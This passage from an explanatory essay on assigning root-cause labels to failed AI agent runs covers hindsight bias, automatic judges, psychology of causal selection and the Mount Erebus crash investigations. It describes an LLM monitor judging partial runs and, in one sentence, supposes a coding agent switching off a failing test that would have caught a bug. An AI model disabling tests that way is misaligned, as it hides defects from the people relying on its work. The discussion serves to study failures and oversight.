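Other material can also reveal the outcome. The history of a run may contain feedback from an evaluator, which *LongRCA Bench* leaves in place. A draft label has the same effect if it points the annotator to a step that a model chose after reading the whole run. The summaries that helped *LongRCA Bench* annotators navigate long histories are safer, because they describe what the agents did without suggesting a cause. A summary of later steps would still have to stay hidden until the annotator reached them.

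The strictest method is to reveal the steps one at a time and record a judgment before showing the next. The annotator then sees roughly what the agent saw, and later events cannot influence the judgment. But the annotator cannot tell which errors the agent will repair. The method could produce early labels if people flag every oddity, or late ones if they wait for clear proof of an error.

### A monitor that could not see the ending

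Zhao and colleagues tried this last method with a model instead of a person. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 openings, cut at various points from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. In one condition the model received only the task's name with each opening, and in the other it also received the task's main requirements.

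When the model flagged a run as past lock-in, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 18.2% of the openings that were past lock-in with the task name alone, and 28.8% with the requirements. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. It raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early openings of successful runs, so it was not simply predicting that hard tasks fail.

Having the requirements helped most with errors that look like normal work to someone who does not know exactly what the user asked for. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for errors where the agent neglected a stated requirement, and from 15% to 32% for errors where it acted on a false assumption. Recall rose only from 38% to 42% for problems in the environment, such as an external obstacle that blocks the agent, because these were easier to see without the requirements. A collector who hides the outcome from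 annotators should therefore still show them the requirements. The agent had these from the start, so they do not reveal the outcome.

People placed the lock-in labels after reading complete runs, starting from drafts by another Claude model. When the monitor disagreed with a label, it may have missed something visible at the time, or the label may rest on something that only later steps revealed. The low recall doesn't show that most failures are visible only in hindsight, because the figure doesn't separate these two cases.

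The early-warning figure needs even more care. The question was whether lock-in had already happened, so a model that noticed a serious but still fixable error should have answered no. There was also little time for a warning, since the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. A monitor that looked for the decisive error instead of lock-in might do better.

A human expert might notice more than this model did, or might get bored during a long run and notice less. The experiment shows that a judge that hasn't seen the ending can be accurate when it flags an error and still miss most failures. If people behave the same way, labels collected one step at a time will need a second pass with the whole run visible.

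### Automatic judges with and without the correct answer

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step in transcripts from Who&When, sometimes with the correct answer to the user's question and sometimes without it. The model either read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, or used a binary search, repeatedly choosing which half of the transcript contained the mistake.

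The collection has 126 runs from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and 58 from one hand-built system. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge named the same step as the human annotators.

| Reading method | Assembled teams, with answer | Assembled teams, without | Hand-built system, with answer | Hand-built system, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.50 | 13.53 | 5.26 | 3.51 |
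| Step by step | 25.51 | 15.31 | 7.02 | 8.77 |
| Binary search | 23.98 | 16.59 | 6.90 | 6.90 |

Zhang and colleagues' table shows that giving the judge the task's correct answer always improved its accuracy in naming the responsible agent but not always in naming the step, although they write that accuracy improved in every case. Without the answer, the judge named the step slightly more accurately when it read the assembled teams' runs all at once and when it read the hand-built system's runs step by step. With binary search on the hand-built system's runs, it scored the same either way.

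The exceptions are small, since one run out of 58 is about 1.7 percentage points and each difference for the hand-built system amounts to a single run. The clear gains are for the assembled teams, where giving the judge the answer added about ten points for step-by-step reading and seven for binary search. A judge that reads a run in order has few other signs that the agents are heading towards a wrong answer.

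These results do not measure hindsight bias, because every run in the collection had failed and only the judge's access to the correct answer varied. The answer can legitimately help a judge by showing that a claim in the transcript is false. It can also lead the judge to blame an agent for trusting a source that looked reliable. Either effect would count as an improvement if it led the judge to the step that the human annotators had marked. The annotators also knew that the runs had failed, so agreement with their labels cannot show that a judge is free of hindsight bias.

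The scores are now mainly of historical interest. *LongRCA Bench* repeated the test on Who&When with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and five existing methods, including these three, identified the right step in 30.4% to 36.4% of runs.

### Reading all at once or step by step

With GPT-4o, reading step by step gave the highest step accuracy in three of the four comparisons in the table. This advantage depended on counting only exact matches as correct. When answers within five steps of the human label also counted, reading all at once scored 43.1% on the hand-built system's runs, and reading step by step scored 33.6%. Reading everything at once was better for locating the general area of the mistake, while reading in order sometimes helped the judge pick the exact step.

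The order is mostly reversed in *LongRCA Bench*, where runs are much longer, with a median of 145 steps against 10 in Who&When. On the benchmark's 1,140 failed runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the labelled step 7.6% of the time when it read the whole run at once and 5.3% when it read step by step. In a smaller test on 200 runs, reading all at once did better with four of the five models. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 17% against 13%, a difference of eight runs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did better reading step by step, by two runs.

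One plausible reason is that a judge stopping at the first mistake cannot check whether the agent repairs it later. The judge could follow its instructions and still name a step the annotators had rightly ruled out. The two collections also differ in their tasks and in how their agents work together, so the reversal cannot be attributed to length or reading order alone.

The strongest method in *LongRCA Bench* reads the complete record and collects suspicious steps. It then works backwards to the instructions that led to them and checks whether those instructions already contained the error. It finds the labelled step 24.1% of the time on the full collection. In 41 runs where the error began in an instruction from one agent to another, 40% of its answers were late, compared with 51% when the researchers removed the backward comparison. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but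 the result fits the idea that tracing an error back to its source helps prevent late labels. It does not show whether the same habit makes people too ready to blame early steps.

None of these comparisons involved people labeling the same transcripts with and without seeing the result, so they cannot show which method is best for human annotators.

### Asking before and after

Until someone makes that comparison, a reasonable compromise is to have annotators label each run twice. In the first reading, the annotator sees the task and its requirements but not the result, the hidden tests or any model's proposed label. The steps appear in order, perhaps in blocks of ten to save time. The annotator marks any step that was a mistake given what the agent knew at that point, and cannot change these marks later. In the second reading, the annotator sees the whole run and its result, and marks the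 step where a different action would probably have made the run succeed.

Annotators should judge each step before they learn the outcome, because they cannot reliably disregard it afterwards. Once they know the outcome, they can reconsider their first answer. Keeping both answers lets the collector measure how often learning the outcome changes an annotator's mind. Some of those changes will be corrections, so the collector should not treat every one as bias.

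The extra reading takes a lot of time. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per run even with the full record. A team that wants labels only for restarting failed runs can skip the first reading, and a team with a tight budget can do it on a sample. The first reading is most valuable when the labels will train a verifier that judges steps as they happen, because the verifier will not have the outcome either.

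In the git run, an annotator might pass over step 2 on the first reading and mark it only after seeing the error message at step 23. The first answer would still be useful because it suggests that a verifier reading the transcript as it unfolds may also miss this mistake.

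## Which event in a chain people call the cause

An annotator who has read a whole run, including the ending, often finds several steps that each had to go wrong for the run to fail, but the label allows only one, so the annotator must choose. People make similar choices, called causal selection, in everyday life. For example, they say that a spark caused a fire, even though the fire also needed oxygen.

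Psychologists have found that people tend to single out the first event as the cause when each event brings about the next, and the last event when the events are independent. Both patterns have exceptions. An important one concerns people who act on someone else's instructions, as AI agents do in many teams.

### First in a chain, last in a series

Wells, Taylor and Turtle studied chains of events in 1987. *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations* (Segura and McCloy, 2003) says that people who imagine how things could have gone differently tend to undo the first event in such a chain. This makes sense because removing the first event removes everything that followed from it. If an agent opens the wrong configuration file, writes code for the wrong database and then fails its tests, opening the right file would have prevented all of it.

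In 1990, Miller and Gunasegaram studied independent events using a two-coin game. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins £1,000 if the coins match. Jones goes first and tosses a head. Cooper then tosses a tail, so neither wins anything. Most people thought the outcome could most easily have been different if Cooper had tossed a head. They also expected Cooper to feel guiltier than Jones, and Jones to blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones. Neither player did anything wrong, and a different toss by either would have won them both the money.

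The result seems reliable. Killingberg (2023) repeated the coin game with 211 participants and a related study with 664, and both times people tended to change the more recent event. Nordbø (2023), in *Revisiting Temporality Effect*, also replicated the coin game result, including the judgments of guilt and blame. Nordbø found the same tendency in a game with a good outcome, which suggests that it does not depend on wanting to blame someone for a loss. Both papers are bachelor's theses from the same university with the same supervisor, so they are not fully independent.

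Coin tosses are unlike most of what people or agents do, so Segura and McCloy tried a more ordinary story. They told 132 students about Maria, who does some household tasks, leaves home and has a car accident. The students completed a sentence about which task she could have skipped to avoid the accident. With nine tasks in the story, 26% chose the last one and 8% the first. With six tasks, 18% chose the last, but almost as many chose the third. With three tasks, 29% chose the last and 19% the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

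Segura and McCloy suggest that people treat unrelated chores as a sequence only when there are enough of them. If so, people might prefer late steps more strongly in a long transcript than in a short one, though nine chores are far fewer than 150 steps. Even with nine chores, most students did not choose the last one.

The students were choosing an event to change, and people may change one event while calling another the cause. This difference is smaller for annotators, because an annotator who asks which correction would have saved the run is also imagining changed events.

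### How much each event changed the odds

Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed one explanation for both patterns. People judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened:

*change at event k = P(outcome | events 1 to k) − P(outcome | events 1 to k − 1)*

The event that most changes the probability of the outcome gets the most causal credit. The chance of losing is 1/2 before anyone tosses a coin, and it is still 1/2 after Jones tosses heads, because Cooper could toss either side. It rises to 1 when Cooper tosses tails. Only Cooper's toss changed the probability, so Cooper gets all the credit for the loss.

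The same calculation can be applied to an agent that makes several separate attempts. Suppose it searches five websites for a fact, each search has a 50% chance of finding it, and all five fail. At the start, the chance that every search will fail is 1/32. The failures raise it to 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and then 1. The first failed search therefore adds about 3 percentage points and the last adds 50, although the agent did the same thing each time. A reader who labels the step that most raised the chance of failure will choose the last search.

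In a chain of dependent steps, the first mistake often makes the biggest difference because the later steps follow almost automatically. But this depends on whether a later step could have stopped the error. In the hotel booking run, the planner wrote pounds instead of dollars at step 4, and a checker at step 8 missed it. The table gives invented chances of failure after each step, first with a checker that rarely notices currencies and then with one that nearly always does.

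| Point in the run | Failure chance, weak checker | Increase | Failure chance, strong checker | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4 | 10% | | 10% | |
| Step 4: planner writes pounds | 70% | 60 | 20% | 10 |
| Step 6: agent reserves the room | 75% | 5 | 22% | 2 |
| Step 8: checker approves | 95% | 20 | 95% | 73 |
| Step 10: payment | 100% | 5 | 100% | 5 |

The planner's mistake counts as the main cause when the checker is weak, which agrees with the rule in *LongRCA Bench*. When the checker is strong, the main cause is the missed check, which agrees with the rule for checkers in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Two annotators could therefore disagree about this run just because they rate the checker differently. The prediction that people favour the first event in a chain holds only when the later steps were unlikely to break the chain.

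Spellman tested the account in four experiments with college students and found the predicted effect in both kinds of sequence. Killingberg's thesis included a variation with 327 participants in which two players each drew a marble from a sack of 30 red and 70 blue ones and lost if the colours differed. If the first marble goes back into the sack, the chance of losing starts at 42%. When the first player draws red, the chance rises to 70%, and a blue marble from the second player raises it to 100%. These increases are 28 and 30 points, so under the account the two players should share the blame almost equally. When the first player draws blue, the chance of losing falls to 30%, and a red marble from the second player then adds 70 points, so the second player should get nearly all the blame.

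Killingberg found that the odds affected people's tendency to change the later event, which fits the general idea. But Nordbø concluded from the findings of *Revisiting Temporality Effect* that explanations based on imagined alternatives do better than Spellman's. In a variation by Nordbø, the preference for the last event disappeared and even reversed, which Nordbø took as a sign that choice may matter.

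Spellman also found that the order in which people learn about events affects their judgments, which matters here because several teams tell annotators to work backwards from the failure. Someone who learns of Cooper's tail first still puts the chance of losing at 1/2, and Jones's head then makes the loss certain. By this reasoning, reading backwards should move labels towards earlier steps. But Segura and McCloy describe experiments by Byrne and colleagues in which people still undid the second player's action when they read about that player first. Perhaps reading order matters more when people judge causes than when they imagine alternatives. The evidence is too mixed to rely on backward reading to correct labels that fall too late.

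The account is also difficult to apply to annotators because it uses the probabilities that someone would assign before knowing the result. An annotator who knows that the run failed can easily misjudge them.

### Recent events are easier to imagine differently

Byrne, Culhane and Tasso (1995), in *The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been*, offered another explanation for the preference for the last event, based on what people imagine. A reader of the coin game could imagine changing either toss, but may take Jones's toss of heads as given and ask what Cooper should have tossed to match it. In their work, the preference disappeared when the first event no longer set the context for the second.

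Quillien, O'Neill and Henne model this idea in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*. Their model generates many imagined versions of what happened. In each version, it either keeps an event as it was or redraws it at random, possibly with the same result. An event counts as more causal the more closely it correlates with the outcome across these versions.

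Suppose the reader imagines the coin game many times, keeping Jones's toss 90% of the time and Cooper's 20% of the time, with a fresh toss otherwise. Across these games, the correlation with losing is about 0.90 for Cooper's tail and 0.09 for Jones's head. If the reader kept both tosses equally often, the two correlations would be the same. Cooper gets the blame only because the reader more readily imagines the later toss coming out differently.

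Quillien and colleagues fitted the model to ratings that Thanawala and Erb collected in 2024. In the story, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, and Brad switches on a scanner that would block it. Clara disconnects the scanner, and the package arrives. Participants read these actions in different orders. The best-fitting model kept the first event unchanged with probability 0.92, the second with 0.71 and the third with 0.17. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings.

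A simpler model, in which people add some causal credit to whatever happened later, correlated at 0.81. It failed when Anna acted first, Clara second and Brad last, because participants gave Anna more causal credit than Clara, although Clara had acted later. The imagination model can explain this result. Brad acted last, so readers easily imagine him leaving the scanner off, and then it makes no difference whether Clara disconnected it, while the package still depended on Anna. However, this evidence comes from one story and only eight average ratings.

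A case like Clara's can arise in agent transcripts when a coding agent switches off a failing test that would have caught a bug. If readers behave like Thanawala and Erb's participants, they will be more inclined to blame the agent's switching it off when that happened after the bug was introduced than when it happened before.

As Quillien and colleagues recount, Henne and colleagues argued in 2021 that people's tendency to imagine changing recent events can explain why they sometimes favour the last event as the cause and sometimes the first. People favour the last event when both events were necessary, as in the coin game, and the first when either was enough by itself. Suppose an agent puts a wrong total in a report and later saves the report under the wrong name, and the official test checks both. If a reader imagines the right name but leaves the total alone, the run still fails, so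 the naming mistake seems not to matter and the reader blames the total.

Spellman's account leads to the same answer here, because the wrong total had already made failure certain. Neither mistake qualifies under the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues use, because correcting only one would not have prevented the failure. An annotator who must still choose a step may well choose the first mistake, so the collector can learn little from that label about how carefully the annotator traced the cause.

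### Where people stop at a deliberate act

Position in the chain is only one influence. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that when people trace an outcome back through its causes, they tend to stop at a free and deliberate human act. If one person throws a lighted cigarette into a shrub and another pours petrol on the flames, people will treat the second person as the cause of the larger fire. If wind had spread the flames instead, they would trace the larger fire back to the cigarette.

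*Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers) compares Hart and Honoré's theory with later psychological experiments and finds good support for its two main principles, choice and abnormality. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the events in sequences that ended badly. Participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional ones, gave more causal weight to events closer to the outcome, and held people less responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen.

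Cases where one agent instructs another are harder, because the second agent acts deliberately but would not have acted without the first agent's instructions. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, studied such a case between people, using a story loosely based on a real murder. Adam gives Ben detailed instructions to attack Veronica, Ben attacks her, and she dies. Ben says he would not have done it without the instructions.

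The 90 participants gave 58.4% of the causal responsibility to Ben, who obeyed an order, and 41.6% to Adam, who gave it, averaged over two ways of asking. This goes against the usual preference for the first event in a dependent chain, which would point to Adam. People may easily trace a cause back from one domino to another, but not from a person who obeys an order to the person who gave it.

The size of this preference depended on what Adam had wanted. In another of the experiments, which had 136 participants, those who read that Adam had told Ben only to "rough up" Veronica rated Ben's causal responsibility at 95.4 out of 100 and Adam's at 80.3. When Adam had told Ben to kill her, the ratings were 91.8 and 88.9, too close to count as a real difference. Whether Ben himself meant to kill her did not noticeably affect how people divided responsibility between the two men.

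People also rated both men somewhat less responsible when Veronica survived the attack and later died in a fall caused by her injury, but both men's average ratings stayed above 75.

### An instruction between two AI agents

Hart and Honoré's principle gives a sensible answer for the hotel booking if one applies the legal requirement that the later act be free, deliberate and informed. The booking agent's act was not informed, because it did not know that the user had set the limit in dollars. The search for a cause should therefore continue back to the planner at step 4.

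In the variant where the user gave no currency, the booking agent had seen the dollar limit in the user's profile, so the search should stop at step 6, as it does under the rule in *TRAJDEBUG*. To use this test, the annotator only has to ask what the agent knew and which options it had, without deciding whether software has free will.

Readers without such a rule may be less careful. If they treat the booking agent as people treated Ben, some will mark the reservation even in the original run, two steps after the faulty instruction. The results with Adam's two instructions suggest that this will happen less often when the instruction contains the error, and more often when the receiving agent goes beyond the instruction. This is a guess based on a story about a murder, and a currency mistake is unlikely to stir the same feelings. Participants who could rate Adam and Ben freely gave both high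 scores, but annotators who can mark only one step have to leave out one of the two agents.

The preference for deliberate acts can also keep people from placing the label too late. An error message is a tool's output rather than the agent's decision, so a reader looking for a choice has a reason to check the earlier steps. If a website times out and the agent invents the missing figure, the same reader will probably mark the invention rather than the timeout.

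An unusual event can pull a label earlier or later in the chain. Segura and McCloy gave another 117 students a version of Maria's morning in which she did eight chores and also read a magazine for pleasure. Overall, 30% of the students undid reading the magazine, although it had no more to do with the accident than ironing did. No chore reached 10%. The magazine's share was 31% when it came first, 19% in the middle and 40% last. Similarly, an odd but harmless step in a transcript, such as the search for the wrong dates that the planner soon repaired, could attract an early label because it stands out.

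### From short stories to long transcripts

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers, not engineers or professional investigators. They read short stories, usually about people, and used their own idea of what a cause is. Annotators work from written definitions, which may override their habits. For the browsing agent that kept searching for arrival times, Spellman's account suggests a label on one of the last attempts, but Barke and colleagues put it on step 5. A single label proves little, but it shows that annotators don't always follow the habit.

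A more basic difference is that the stories describe every candidate cause, including Jones's coin toss. In the git run, an annotator has to notice that the silence after step 2 mattered. The experiments give some reason to expect that an annotator who notices this will label step 2, because the later trouble follows from it and people tend to favour the first event in such a chain. They give no reason to expect that annotator to choose the error message at step 23, so a label there more likely means that the annotator never found the earlier step.

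Agents that retry a search or try one repair after another are a greater worry, because an annotator may see every attempt and still choose the last one as the cause. To find out whether an annotator missed step 2 or saw it and chose a later step, a collector can ask annotators to list every step they think contributed to the failure before they choose one. If step 2 is missing from the list, the annotator needs help finding it, perhaps from a better view of the transcript. If it is on the list but the annotator labels a later step, the annotator needs a clearer rule for choosing.

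## How accident investigators decide how far back to look

An annotator who lists every step that contributed to a failure also has to decide where the list begins. Accident investigators have the same problem, because nearly every cause they find has a cause of its own, and they can't tell from the chain of causes alone where to stop. For example, a train might pass a red signal because the driver misread it. The driver misread it because the sun was behind the signal, and an engineer had put the signal there to save money.

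### Stop rules

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error in hazardous plants, argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding causes after an accident depends on a practical "stop-rule" for ending the analysis. Investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause or one with a known remedy, or when they run out of evidence.

Each of these rules could produce a late label in the git run, where the agent built a website in the wrong folder. An annotator who has often seen agents fail at git may recognise the error message at step 23 and look no further. A developer who wants a quick repair may stop at step 6, because it is easy to tell the agent to check that its git commands worked. An annotator reading backwards may be unable to trace the cause back through the sixteen steps of error-free page-building before step 23. None of them has misread anything,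 but they stopped in different places because they differed in experience, aims and patience.

Rasmussen also observed that the "root cause" is typically an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. He thought this was partly because it is hard to trace causes back through a person. An investigator can trace a broken valve back to corrosion and a missed inspection, but the reasons for a decision are mostly in someone's head. Annotators have similar trouble with a language model. They can read the reasoning it wrote at step 2 but usually can't tell why it wrote that.

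### The people nearest the accident

The psychologist James Reason distinguished *active failures* from *latent conditions*. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and have almost immediate effects. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators create, sometimes years earlier, and that do no visible harm until they combine with something else. In the hotel booking, the reservation for 390 pounds is an active failure. If a developer had told the checker to look only at the dates, that instruction would be a latent condition.

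Even a plain violation can have earlier causes. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason compares routine violations to the muddy tracks people make across a park when the official paths are longer. Clumsy procedures encourage such shortcuts, and so does an organisation that rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance. An investigator who stops at the broken rule will blame the people who broke it and miss these causes.

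Reason and several co-authors wrote in a book on aviation that investigators treat an organisation's usual practices as irrelevant "standing conditions" and reason backwards until they reach someone who broke a rule. The result is a verdict such as "pilot error". The pilots' association website erebus.co.nz quotes the book on its page *Hon. Justice Peter Mahon*.

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) connected this habit with hindsight, which makes an operator who missed a warning sign look careless. They wanted investigators to treat "human error" as the start of an inquiry and ask why the action had seemed sensible to the operator.

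In *The Field Guide*, a handbook for investigators, Dekker goes further and denies that accidents have a root or primary cause. He says they result from several factors, each necessary but sufficient only together. If he is right, investigators cannot identify one factor as the cause from the facts alone. But someone with a particular purpose, such as restarting a failed agent, can still have good reason to choose one, without implying that the others mattered less.

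### What studies of investigations have measured

Much of this is argument from well-known cases, but there are some measurements. In a 1987 study, Wagenaar and Groeneweg used reports by the Dutch Shipping Council to trace the causes of 100 accidents at sea. They counted between 7 and 58 causes per accident, with a median of 23. Human error contributed to 96 of the accidents, and in 93 of them several errors, usually made by two or more people, combined. They judged each of these errors necessary for the accident.

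The researchers' result supports Dekker's claim that accidents have many necessary causes, although the number they counted depends on how finely they divided events. They also worked from reports whose writers had already decided how far back to look, so the study cannot show what investigators would have found by looking further back.

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals for their assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factor they covered, and how they organised the investigation. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect lead to the accident. The factors were generally human, technical, organisational or related to information.

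The researchers conclude, as their title says, that the causes investigators find reflect the model behind their method. This is plausible, but the researchers compared manuals and did not watch investigators use them. To test the conclusion directly, researchers could give the same accident file to investigators trained on different manuals and compare the causes they report.

In 2010, the same three researchers studied actual practice more directly by interviewing 22 accident investigators in Sweden. They found that many investigations stop at "preventable causes", for which a practical remedy is already available. This agrees with Rasmussen's second stop rule, though interviews with 22 people cannot show how often investigations stop there.

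An investigation method can also lead investigators to look beyond the operator's actions. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) describes a method, used in the Swedish nuclear industry since the 1990s, that gives equal weight to human, organisational and technical factors. An investigator following it is less likely to stop at a technician's slip, but may feel obliged to report an organisational cause even when that cause made little difference.

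### The crash on Mount Erebus

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight from Auckland struck the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano on Ross Island in Antarctica. All 257 people on board died. The aircraft was working normally and flying in clear air beneath a layer of cloud.

*Judgments of the Court of Appeal of New Zealand* (Woodhouse, Cooke and colleagues, 1981) describes how the route changed. The airline originally planned to fly over Ross Island at 16,000 feet or more. But from 1978, the flight plan in its computer ended about 25 miles to the west, in McMurdo Sound, a wide stretch of flat sea ice. A member of the navigation section testified that he must have typed 164 degrees of longitude instead of 166. Pilots commonly flew down the Sound anyway, sometimes below 6,000 feet, the lowest altitude the official rules allowed.

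Nineteen days before the flight, Captain Jim Collins attended a briefing where a sample flight plan showed the route down the Sound. About six hours before departure, the navigation section changed the final point, which moved the route back over the volcano. Nobody told the crew, who entered the new figures into the aircraft's computer. Navigation staff later testified that they thought the change had moved the point only about two miles.

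Near Ross Island, Collins descended in two loops through a gap in the cloud and then followed the computer's route south, first at 2,000 feet and then at 1,500. A snow slope lay ahead under solid cloud. In that light, snow without rocks or other landmarks can look level even where it rises steeply, an illusion known as whiteout. Collins said that they were 26 miles north and would have to climb out. He and the first officer were discussing which way to turn when the ground warning sounded, about six seconds before impact.

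### Two official answers

Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, made the first report in 1980. He said the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area where the surface and horizon were hard to see, when the crew was not certain of its position, and the crew's failure to detect the rising ground.

Chippindale had also considered earlier events. He criticised the briefing, the airline's checks on its flight plans and the government inspectors' work, and recorded that nobody had told the crew about the changed route. But he found no evidence that the old route had misled them. The news agency PA reported in *No ‘definite’ cause found for DC10 Erebus crash* that he had struggled to find an "ultimate cause" and so gave "the last thing that made the accident inevitable" instead.

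This resembles the inevitability formula in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Chippindale thought the accident was not inevitable until the aircraft had reached 1,500 feet and kept heading for the island. Even then, a turn to the north could have saved it. A rule based on inevitability tends to select a late event, and here it selected a decision by the people nearest the accident.

The government then appointed a judge, Peter Mahon, to hold a public inquiry. He heard 52 witnesses over 75 days, according to NZHistory's *The Inquiry and Mahon’s report*. In the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), Mahon listed ten factors and concluded that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. They included Collins's trust in the navigation system, the lack of a map showing the computer's route, the late change to that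 route, the failure to tell the crew about the change, the controllers' invitation to descend to 1,500 feet, Collins's decision to accept it, and the whiteout.

The airline's lawyers asked Mahon only to list the contributing causes. He agreed that a list was enough to prevent further accidents, but his terms of reference required him to say whether anyone's blameworthy act or omission had caused or contributed to the crash. He found that only two of the ten factors came from such acts or omissions, the missing map and the failure to tell the crew about the route change. He wrote that the "dominant" cause was the airline changing the route without telling the crew. He attributed that mistake to incompetent administrative procedures and found that no error by the crew had contributed to the crash.

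Mahon called this cause dominant partly because it alone had operated from before take-off until the impact. That is unconvincing, since the crew lacked a proper map for just as long. He argued more convincingly that the whiteout in front of Erebus would not have affected an aircraft flying down the Sound, and that only the changed route brought this one to the mountain.

### One recording, two readings

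Chippindale and Mahon disagreed about what the crew knew, as well as about how far back to look. Woodhouse and colleagues explain that both men studied the recording of the last 30 minutes in the cockpit and had trouble working out what was said and by whom. Chippindale thought the two flight engineers had voiced mounting alarm, but Mahon found that neither had said anything to the pilots that suggested doubt about their position.

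Mahon also relied on evidence from Collins's wife and two daughters that Collins had plotted the route at home the night before. He inferred that Collins must have had a printout of the old flight plan and therefore had good reason to think he was over the Sound. Chippindale later questioned this evidence, partly because Collins's wife had not mentioned the plotting when he visited her.

The choice of cause depends heavily on this dispute. If the crew did not know where they were, flying on at 1,500 feet was a serious error whatever the airline had done. If they had good reason to be sure of their position, the decision looks much more reasonable, and investigators should look further back for a mistake by the people who misled them. The rule in *TRAJDEBUG* about what an agent could have known depends on the same question.

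Mahon imagined a version of the flight in which the cloud parted for a moment, the crew saw the mountain, and the aircraft climbed away. He expected that an inquiry would then have put the airline on the defensive and that little would have been heard about the pilots' reliance on their instruments or their low altitude, even though the crew's decisions up to that moment would have been the same. His main concern was that the pilots in the imagined inquiry would have been alive to explain themselves and produce their maps, although the contrast resembles outcome bias.

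### The dispute since 1981

Mahon also accused airline witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies". The Court of Appeal ruled that he had exceeded his powers and breached natural justice in making this finding, and the Privy Council in London rejected his appeal in 1983. According to erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement*, the council saw no organised deception but did acknowledge "inexcusable blunders" by the airline's management. The rulings damaged Mahon's reputation, but neither court ruled on the cause of the crash, so they did not settle whether he was right about the route.

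An American judge considered the crew's conduct again when victims' relatives sued the United States over the actions of Navy air traffic controllers in Antarctica. Greene (1988), in *Beattie v. United States*, found fault with both the airline and the crew. He listed six failings by the crew, including that they did not plot their position from the navigation system, did not use the aircraft's radar to find their location, and flew on as the weather worsened. The crew had the new coordinates, and marking them on a map would have shown that the route led to Ross Island.

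Greene and Mahon even drew different lessons from the same landmark. Beaufort Island appeared on the right of the aircraft, but it would have been on the left if the flight had been going down the Sound. Greene counted the crew's failure to notice this against them. Mahon's Royal Commission report instead criticised the regulator for letting the airline send captains who had never flown to Antarctica. Mahon reasoned that if Collins had flown there before, he would have recognised Beaufort Island and realised that something was wrong. Both may be right, since a lack of preparation can be part of the reason a pilot misses a sign he should have noticed.

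Chippindale still held that Collins was wrong to go below 6,000 feet, whatever had happened to the coordinates. Mahon answered that the official limits were unrealistic and that airline and government officials knew pilots ignored them. The Privy Council gave him some support on this point, finding that executive pilots who denied specific knowledge of flights below 6,000 feet had testified falsely. If managers knew about the low flights and tolerated them, the flights were routine violations of the kind Reason describes, and the broken rule explains less about the accident than it first appears to.

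The official position has moved towards Mahon's. The government, which owned the airline at the time of the crash, did not formally present his report to Parliament until 1999. In 2019 the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, apologised for the airline's actions, which she said had "ultimately caused the loss of the aircraft" (RNZ, 2019). The apology added no new evidence about what the crew knew, and according to Te Ara's *The 1979 Erebus crash*, people still debate which factor mattered most.

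### The case for stopping sooner

Critics of this approach can point out that Mahon could have gone further back. If the navigation section had not mistyped the longitude in 1978, the sample flight plan at the briefing would have shown the route over the volcano, and Collins would have had no reason to expect a route over the Sound. Mahon could also have traced the crash to the system that let the mistake go unnoticed for 14 months, or to the airline's decision to offer the flights at all. Each of these was arguably necessary for the crash, but the earlier causes explain less about this particular flight.

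Reason himself came to worry that the search for distant causes had gone too far. Organisations often have the same latent conditions whether or not they have accidents, so those conditions cannot explain why one organisation had an accident on a particular day. They may still make accidents more likely, but an investigator needs to compare many flights to find out.

Looking further back can also excuse real errors. After Mahon's report, the *Daily Telegraph*'s air correspondent objected, in NZPA's *Sharp reaction to report*, that a computer-prepared flight plan did not absolve a crew of responsibility for the aircraft's safety. Explaining a decision is different from excusing it, as Woods and Dekker could reply, but an investigator who stops after explaining why a decision made sense has not asked whether a careful person would have made it.

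Investigators can't answer that question from the facts about the chain. Greene thought a careful crew would have checked its position, while Mahon thought this crew had no reason to doubt it. Annotators have to make the same kind of judgment about step 2 of the git run.

### What carries over to transcripts

Annotators have a much better record than the Erebus investigators had. Mahon had to infer from a family's memories which flight plan Collins had used, whereas an annotator can usually see which file an agent opened and what was in it. The transcript also shows which agent wrote each message. Annotators should therefore have to stop for lack of evidence less often, although in a long transcript they may run out of time first.

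Researchers can also often re-run the agent to test a suspected cause, while Mahon could only reason that the crash would not have happened if any one of his ten factors had been absent. Re-running is harder when the agent has changed something outside the researcher's control, such as a live website or a bank balance.

A transcript leaves out most of the decisions that developers made beforehand. They chose the model, wrote its instructions, and decided which tools it had and which agents would check its work. In the git run, a developer could have set the terminal program to report the current folder after every command, which might have let the agent notice its mistake immediately. The decision not to do this isn't a step in the transcript, so people labeling steps can't mark it.

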